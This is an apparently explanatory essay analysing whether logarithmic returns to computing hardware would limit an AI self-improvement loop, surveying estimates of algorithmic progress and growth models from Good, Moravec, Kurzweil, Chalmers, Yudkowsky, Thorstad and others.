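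The result depends heavily on which LLaMA generation one uses. LLaMA 2 gives a fourfold gain a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, because compute helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) the same month. It estimates how fast the training compute that other developers need to match a level of performance falls once somebody has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold on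 a weighted average. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was a twentyfold fall, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

The lines for individual scores gave rates from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and several had only two or three points. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When the author excluded them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought such a wide spread made the method unreliable. Newer models also tend to do more reasoning before they answer, so part of the saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute used to run them.

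Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated industry-wide progress from the advantages of particular companies. Across 809 models, industry-wide progress cut the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period they studied, or about 3.5-fold a year. Individual models differed much more. Even after accounting for developer and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Some of that gap must come from specialisation or errors in the data, but it suggests that many models fall well short of what known methods could achieve.

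Compute mattered far more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of their performance to it. They estimate that the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, or more than 12 doublings, whereas shared progress was equivalent to about three doublings. The 5,000-fold figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, the last top-scoring model in the period.

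### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues checked the historical estimate of 22,000 by experiment. They removed the main innovations of the past decade from a small language model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100.

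They found a likely explanation by comparing two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, can process a whole passage at once during training. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. In the formula, the change raised b as well as a.

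When the results are extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. The better balance of model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP might have gained only twentyfold from the same decade of research.

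This makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers. If developers invent nothing new and keep building the same kind of mixture-of-experts model with ever more compute, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

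The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive, but it comes from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation for 2023 extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers also have much less practice tuning LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the estimates disagree

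| Source | Period | What is held fixed | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Accuracy in predicting text | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | The same, at the largest scale | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Score on one test | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | To 2025 | Ability of leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
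| MIRI | 2023–2025 | A score that others have already reached | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of performance, but it isn't evidence that the first model to reach that level could have done so with so little. The figures for leading models are therefore more relevant than MIRI's to the ceiling on given hardware.

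The estimates also differ in whether they include later stages of training and better data. Patel and Han tested the effect of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text alone cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better designs alone cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or only 1.57-fold a year, which is well short of the product of the two separate savings. The models were small and the tests were easy. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that many design changes mainly kept the training of large models from breaking down.

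Similar numbers can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates that imply gains of three- to fourfold a year. It argues that they measure quite different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and one concerns the cost of running it.

Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The pace is therefore very uncertain, though nearly all the evidence points to substantial gains. Even threefold a year is worth 1.6 doublings of hardware, so if that rate held on a fixed computer, effectiveness would keep rising by 1.6b a year. Logarithmic returns to hardware would then not prevent steady improvement. But if most gains appear only as training runs grow, the rate would not hold on a fixed computer.

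### Whether better algorithms need better hardware

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to explain why hardware and software advance at such similar rates, which he judged to be well within a factor of two of each other, even though different people improve them in very different ways. He suggested that better hardware might itself lead to better software. The similarity is probably due in part to the choice of examples, since Sherry and Thompson found little or no improvement in half of the algorithm families they studied.

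Hardware can still matter a great deal because researchers need fast machines to test ideas. In chess, detecting a change that makes a program two Elo points stronger takes about 60,000 games when half of them end in draws. At a minute per game, that takes six weeks on one computer, or more than 11 years on a computer a hundred times slower. Stockfish's developers have made many improvements of about this size. The finished program runs well on old machines, but the developers could hardly have found these improvements using them.

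A larger machine can make a method with a high overhead worthwhile. In an invented example, one method takes 2^n steps to solve a problem of size n, and another, because of its overhead, takes a million times n³ steps.

| Steps available | Largest problem, first method | Largest problem, second method |
|---|---|---|
| A billion | 29 | 10 |
| A trillion | 39 | 100 |

The second method is worse on the smaller machine, so nobody would use it there. A programmer who moves to the larger machine and switches methods goes from 29 to 100. The new hardware alone would have added 10, and the new method alone would have subtracted 19, so there is no correct way to divide the gain of 71 between hardware and method. The history of AI has similar cases. Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. AlphaFold and the learned weather models take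 little compute to run but needed a great deal to train.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a team at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest advances in AI had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme form of this dependence as

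C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until T grows as well.

The same paper offers another reading of the evidence, in which the historical record understates how many methods could save compute at a fixed size. Developers who expect much more compute next year have good reason to look for methods that suit large machines. Had compute stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that save compute at a fixed size instead, and found more of them.

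If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms will improve more slowly when hardware does. Nobody has been able to test this properly in AI, because developers' total compute has kept growing. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms don't strictly depend on better hardware. Strassen didn't need a computer to find his method, and Epoch AI notes that in one recent year AI models improved although training compute hardly grew. Compute for experiments may still have grown that year, so this is stronger evidence that progress doesn't require larger training runs than that it doesn't require more hardware.

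### Algorithms found by AI

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses hardware to search for algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The method works only where a computer can score the results.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two tables of numbers, each with four rows and four columns, using 48 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49. The new method works even if the entries are complex numbers, and anyone can check it with algebra. Applied repeatedly to tables with 4,096 rows and columns, it would take about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, equivalent to less than a fifth of a doubling of hardware.

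Google reports practical gains of similar size, which it measured itself. A new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources, or a hundredth of a doubling. AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened training by 1 per cent. Its largest reported speed-up of this kind was 32.5 per cent, about 0.4 of a doubling, in a widely used routine for running Transformers.

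A saving of 1 per cent is worth a lot of money to a company that spends billions on computing, but it hardly raises the ceiling. Engineers had already tuned most of this software heavily, so small gains were likely, and they don't show how much a search of this kind would gain by improving ordinary code or inventing a new design for AI models. The Transformer, which people found, was worth hundreds of times more than any of these improvements.

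## What logarithmic returns do to a self-improvement loop

The classic argument for a self-improvement loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

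Edward Felten questioned this in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. He pointed out that exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account at 1 per cent grows exponentially without making its owner rich. In chess, hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while ratings had risen in nearly a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine's ability to design its successor grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Felten wrote this as

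dI/dt = log(I),

where dI/dt is the speed at which intelligence grows. The solution grows roughly as T log T, where T is the time elapsed. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000 it rises 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but admitted that nobody knows whether machine design works like chess.

Besides the logarithm, the equation assumes that a designer of a given ability adds a fixed number of points to machine intelligence each year, however intelligent the machines already are. If the designer instead raises it by a fixed percentage each year, as chip designers have often done with their chips, the equation becomes dI/dt = I log(I), and intelligence grows faster than exponentially even though the logarithm is unchanged.

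Felten's variable I also has to be something like computing power. A chess rating is already roughly a logarithm of the inputs, so taking its logarithm would count the diminishing returns twice.

### Five loops with the same logarithm

Let software effectiveness be E = ln(H), where H is hardware and the constants a and b are left out. The rate at which E rises then equals hardware's percentage growth rate, so E can accelerate only if that percentage increases. Each of five assumptions about hardware gives a different result.

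| Hardware | Equation | Effectiveness E | Hardware H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | dH/dt = 0 | Stops at its ceiling | Constant |
| Grows by an amount proportional to E | dH/dt = cE | About log t | About t log t |
| Grows exponentially for outside reasons | dH/dt = cH | Linear | Exponential |
| Grows at a percentage rate proportional to E | dH/dt = cHE | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Grows at a percentage rate proportional to E^(1+ε) | dH/dt = cHE^(1+ε) | Infinite at a definite date | Infinite at the same date |

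The second row is Felten's equation with H in place of I. In the fourth row, dE/dt = cE, so E grows exponentially. In the last row, dE/dt = cE^(1+ε). If E starts at 1, the solution is

E = (1 − εct)^(−1/ε),

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(εc). Any ε above zero is enough.

Every case in the next table starts at E = 1 and, except where hardware is fixed, at the same rate of growth. The last column uses ε = 0.1.

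| Time | Fixed | Amount proportional to E | Outside growth | Rate proportional to E | Rate proportional to E^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 6 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 11 | 22,026 | Infinite |

Logarithmic returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. Every column uses the same relationship between hardware and effectiveness, and the columns differ only in how effectiveness affects hardware growth.

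After n doublings of hardware, E is roughly proportional to n. If hardware grows at a rate proportional to E, the second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. The sum of these times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so hardware is finite at every date. With ε = 0.1, the nth doubling instead takes 1/n^1.1 as long as the first. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 10.6 years.

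In practice this difference hardly matters. A hundred doublings, which multiply hardware by about 10^30, take 5.2 years in the first case and 4.3 in the second. People living through either would call it an explosion, though only one of the equations has a finite-time singularity.

Physical limits matter more. For E to reach 148, as it does at time 5 in the fourth case, hardware must grow to about 10^64 times the reference machine, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Even a 10^30-fold increase in hardware would add only 69 to E. If the logarithm holds, the loop can produce an enormous amount of hardware, but E will rise by a limited amount before the material runs out. How much that rise changes the world depends on what a one-point increase in E makes possible.

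### The equations of Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec had written down a loop with a logarithm in it two decades before Felten. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, called the world's knowledge W and the speed and memory of computers V. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies V by the same factor:

V = exp(W).

In Moravec's model, knowledge (W) is the logarithm of hardware (V), or W = ln(V). If people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Moravec then supposed that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t rises from a negative number to zero. V is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −0.5 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite as t reaches zero.

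The logarithm doesn't prevent this because Moravec's computers produce knowledge in proportion to V itself. If they produced it in proportion to ln(V), the equation would become dW/dt = W. Knowledge would grow exponentially and hardware doubly exponentially, as in the fourth case above.

He chose the exponential because many inventions multiply each other's effects. A faster sorting method might halve the computation needed, a better processor layout might double the computation from the same circuits, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many into the same space. But he called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. His model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and even to V = W². When he made V proportional to W, the growth was exponential instead.

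Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely for the boundary between growth that becomes infinite in finite time and growth that doesn't. He showed that if x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n), it becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, and an exponent of 1.01 delays it until t = 100. The growth rate x(1 + log x) is also faster than x, but gives only doubly exponential growth. Squaring the logarithmic factor gives a singularity again.

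Kurzweil chose the equation without the square. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he starts with computing power proportional to knowledge and knowledge growing in proportion to computing power, which gives exponential growth. He then adds a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, and a reasonable estimate is log n for a network of n users. The value to all users together is n log n. By analogy, he writes

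dW/dt = W + W ln(W),

which has a doubly exponential solution.

Kurzweil's logarithm speeds growth up because he multiplies W by it, whereas Felten replaces I with its logarithm. Both can claim diminishing returns, since the benefit to each of Kurzweil's users grows slowly, but Kurzweil also counts the growing number of users. He assumes that knowledge benefits from its own size as a network does, and his main support for this in the appendix is his claim that a double exponential fits the history of computing. He preferred this equation to one with a singularity partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

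### Other models of accelerating growth

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from 2010, compares these equations with economic ones. A simple test covers many of them. If a quantity X grows according to

dX/dt = gX^φ,

it grows exponentially when φ is 1, becomes infinite at a definite date when φ is above 1, and grows more slowly than exponentially when φ is below 1. The survey concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

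Some of these models don't involve AI. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that a larger population has more ideas and better technology feeds a larger population. Population then grows in proportion to its square, which gives a finite-time singularity. Historical population figures fit this kind of curve well until about 1970. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that one such model, published in 1960, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

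Sandberg doesn't think a singularity discredits an equation, since physicists still use theories of gravity whose equations break down at some points. The population curve, for example, described a real acceleration, but anyone who relied on it to predict the next fifty years would have been badly wrong.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a model much closer to Good's loop. In his model, computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community of computer scientists is at its original size, and faster in proportion as the community grows. A fixed annual budget buys machines that join the community as researchers. If the first year's budget buys as many machine researchers as there are people, the community's size becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. But Solomonoff assumed that twice the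 computing power does twice the research, so his model leaves out the diminishing returns in dispute here.

The survey also has examples of slow growth. If the amount to discover is finite, knowledge grows exponentially at first and then levels off. According to Rescher's law, named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money invested, though second-rate findings may grow in proportion to the money.

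Robin Hanson's economic model produces fast growth without an intelligence explosion. Once machines can replace skilled workers and factories can make those machines on demand, the economy doubles in months instead of years. The machines don't have to be smarter than people, so poor returns to greater intelligence would not prevent this acceleration.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Philosophers have concentrated on the step from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expects human-level AI to lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last stage depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent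 more intelligent than the last, 50 generations multiply intelligence by 117. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

Percentages of intelligence require a scale with a true zero, which Elo ratings and most other measures of AI lack. A version of the argument with fixed steps avoids this difficulty. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied in a second paper, also called *The Singularity*, that his definitions required each generation to improve on the last by at least some fixed amount, δ, and steps of at least that size eventually pass any level. He accepted that a critic could still deny that every generation can improve by that much.

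The logarithm gives the critic a reason to deny the thesis. If effectiveness E is ln(H), where H is the amount of hardware, and programs are already as effective as their hardware allows, each increase of δ in effectiveness requires e^δ times as much hardware, or about twice as much if δ is 0.69. The thesis can still be true if each generation can obtain that hardware. But whether this takes a week or ten years of building new factories depends on the economy as well as on intelligence.

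Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He argued that fairly small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad objects that this describes a single moment at the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. Both objections are good. Turing's example shows that talent can matter enormously in a new field, but not that it still will after fifty rounds of improvement.

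### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He introduces the problem with the example of a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

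The delay between rounds of improvement matters for AI too. A program that can improve itself by rewriting its code could go through many rounds while one that needs new chips waits for a chip factory. Two systems with equal returns per round could therefore grow at very different speeds.

He describes, but doesn't hold, a position called the "intelligence fizzle". An AI invests an amount of work w and gets back log(w). It adds this to its original work and gets back log(w + log(w)), and further rounds soon stop making any difference. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, total work levels off at 104.65.

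This conclusion depends on starting each round from the original 100. If the AI instead keeps its earlier gains and adds the logarithm of its new total each round, it reaches about 680 after a hundred rounds and never stops growing, much as in Felten's equation. Lasting improvements, such as a better compiler, behave more like this second version. Growth isn't explosive in either version, though it fizzles out only in the first.

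Yudkowsky argues that no single law of returns fits the historical record. Chess ratings rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially. In chipmaking, exponentially growing investment produced exponentially growing performance, and performance doubled faster than investment did. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he thinks the practical advantage is much greater than fourfold. He recommends building a causal model that fits all these cases instead of choosing the case that best matches one's expectations.

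His argument about Moore's law uses this approach. Chip speeds doubled every 18 months while engineers' brains did not get faster. If the engineers ran on their own chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the exact figures, and he accepts that researchers may have to wait for equipment and experiments. But he thinks faster engineers would surely produce faster progress, unless chips happened to become much harder to improve just as machines took over the work.

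### Faster thinking and better thinking

Yudkowsky's engineers think faster without necessarily thinking better. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats gains in speed and gains in intelligence as different kinds of explosion. If a whole simulated society and its surroundings speed up together, its inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. People outside see activity too fast to follow, which might look like random noise, so neither group would necessarily see greater intelligence.

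If only the thinkers speed up, they have longer to consider each observation but receive less new information per hour of thought. Hutter expects them to make better decisions as a result, though perhaps only up to a limit. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's separate objection that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thought.

Running a dog's mind faster wouldn't remove its limits, but running a group of competent researchers faster would let them do more research. Yudkowsky calculates that minds running a million times faster than ours could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and could fit the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing into about 21 hours. If the researchers' work were pure thought, doubling the hardware would double the work they did in a day, even if the quality of the best possible mind grew only with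 the logarithm of hardware. The claim about effectiveness therefore doesn't settle how much research the machine can do. In practice, the researchers would have to wait for experiments and factories, which would reduce the gain.

Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. This matches the fixed-hardware case above, but today's programs may be far less effective than their hardware allows, so they could still improve a lot before progress stops.

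Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an absolute limit. A formal measure he helped to develop runs from 0 to 1, and no agent can exceed a certain maximum score. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, equals the elapsed time, t, with perfect play counted as 1. It reaches 1 at t = 1 without any explosion. The same program's score on the scale 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity at t = 1. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, since the program gets only slightly better towards the end. The same doubt applies to any finite-time singularity that appears on one scale but not another, unless the scale measures something with consequences, such as how fast the system can do research.

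### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the fullest recent case against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach human level. But he denies that there is good evidence for rapid growth continuing until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that continued growth an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

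His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He reports that chipmakers sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by vastly increasing their effort, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. At one doubling every two years, that period contains 21.5 doublings, so each doubling made the next about 14 per cent harder.

Suppose machines take over this research and it keeps getting harder at the same rate. If their output is proportional to the speed of their chips, each doubling of speed doubles their output while the difficulty rises by only 14 per cent, so progress accelerates. If their output instead starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each doubling, it reaches 22.5 after 21.5 doublings, slightly more than the 18 needed to keep progress steady. After 43 doublings the output is 44, but the difficulty has risen 324-fold, so progress slows drastically.

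Thorstad's evidence is compatible with either result. It is a serious objection if research output grows with the logarithm of hardware, but a weak one if output grows in proportion to hardware. It also shows that assuming a growth rate proportional to E, which gave doubly exponential hardware above, is too optimistic if each doubling keeps getting harder.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can stop the process. But under Amdahl's law, a bottleneck limits the speed of research without ending it. If chip research ran permanently ten times as fast and difficulty did not rise, hardware would double every 2.4 months instead of every two years. With logarithmic returns, effectiveness would still grow linearly, but ten times as fast. This would not be an explosion in Thorstad's sense, though many people would find it hard to keep up with.

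Another of his reasons is physical constraints, such as the rising cost and heat of ever-smaller transistors. Chalmers accepted that there must be a limit somewhere, but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near it. Yudkowsky adds that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. An explosion could therefore go far beyond human abilities before it reached a physical limit.

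Thorstad's last reason is that returns to hardware are logarithmic. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites measurements by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Like Swan, he argues that exponential growth in intelligence would then need hardware that grows faster than exponentially.

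Thorstad uses this against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI improves is the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, Bostrom assumed that a system's power doubles every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. If the system then supplies its own design effort in proportion to its power, its power grows at a rate proportional to the square of that power and becomes infinite at a definite date. Thorstad replies that hardware doubled at that pace but intelligence didn't.

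The reply removes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, but slower growth in intelligence doesn't by itself imply that self-improvement would fizzle. If steady effort produced the linear progress, recalcitrance was constant, and a system that supplied its own effort would grow exponentially. If the linear progress took exponentially growing effort, recalcitrance rose exponentially, and self-improvement would slow to a crawl. Progress in chess and weather forecasting is closer to the second case, at least if the added computing power counts as effort.

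Thorstad invited his opponents to supply other performance measures that have grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially, are now an obvious candidate, and they weaken his claim that progress is at best linear on almost any measure. They are less useful as evidence for a self-sustaining loop, because developers greatly increased their spending on compute over the same years, and a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show how much a model speeds up the design of its successor.

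## Measured strength of the feedback in AI research

Whether self-improving AI would speed up or slow down depends largely on two opposing effects. Better software supplies more and better AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists compare these effects using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling efficiency means doing the same job with half the compute. Research input is usually measured in years of researchers' work.

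### Why the threshold is one

Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory whose hardware never changes. The hardware runs 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double the efficiency of their own software. With the new software, the same hardware runs 2,000 researchers of the same quality.

The next doubling is harder because the easiest improvements are gone. If r is 1, it requires twice as much research, but there are twice as many researchers, so it again takes a year. If r is 2, it requires only 1.41 times as much research and takes eight and a half months. If r is 0.5, it requires four times as much research and takes two years.

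| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, although real software would reach the limit set by its hardware long before that.

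The example assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time, whereas large groups tend to duplicate each other's efforts. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a standard equation that allows for this:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β.

A is efficiency, I is the research input at a given moment and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns r are λ/β. Duplication makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual, but for a given r it doesn't change the threshold.

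### Where the logarithm comes in

The logarithmic claim describes performance gained per unit of hardware, while r measures efficiency gained per unit of research. In the formula E = a + b log₂(H), a doubling of efficiency adds b points, just as a doubling of hardware does. In the example, these gains come faster and faster if r is 2, and more and more slowly if r is 0.5. The size of b does not affect their timing, because the laboratory uses its savings to run more copies of its AI instead of a better one.

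Erdil and colleagues studied the development of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted rating gains into efficiency gains using the Stockfish project's figure for b, about 99 Elo points per doubling of speed. They then compared the growth in efficiency with the number of tests the developers ran each day, and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. By this estimate, a Stockfish that could do its own development on fixed hardware would progress more and more slowly.

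But an error in b does cause an error in r. If a doubling of speed were worth only 50 points, as in some matches between recent programs, the same rise in rating would represent twice as many doublings of efficiency. The estimate of r would then be about 1.65, on the other side of the threshold.

The logarithm also matters directly when a laboratory uses its savings to train a more capable AI. The strength of the feedback then depends on how much a given gain in capability improves research.

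### Estimates from existing software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other kinds of software with much less data. For each, they had a single average rate of progress and measured research input by counting the people who had published on the subject. For programs that solve SAT problems, they used a rate of one doubling every two years, which they inferred from Moore's law and a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

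| Source | Software | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear planning problems | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
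| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. For comparison, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the whole US economy. They considered the data only weak evidence that hiring more researchers had raised productivity at all.

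A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish, that gives 55 per cent divided by 23 per cent, or 2.4, nearly three times the result of the fuller analysis. The shortcut works only if both quantities have grown steadily for long enough that their relationship is stable. The fuller analysis therefore makes the chess estimate the most careful in the table, though chess software is the subject least like AI research.

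Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, uses 1.25 as the default in *GATE* (2025), its economic model of automation. More recently, Ho and Whitfill warned in an Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

### Forethought's forecast

Two 2025 reports from the research organisation Forethought make the fullest case that r is high enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered what would happen on fixed hardware once AI could do all AI research. They concluded that the efficiency of AI software has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which would put r above 1. They named two obstacles, a shortage of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. But they thought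 both might shrink, because experiments and training runs need less compute when algorithms are more efficient.

The later report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from an r of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it several times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
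| Methods applied after training improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

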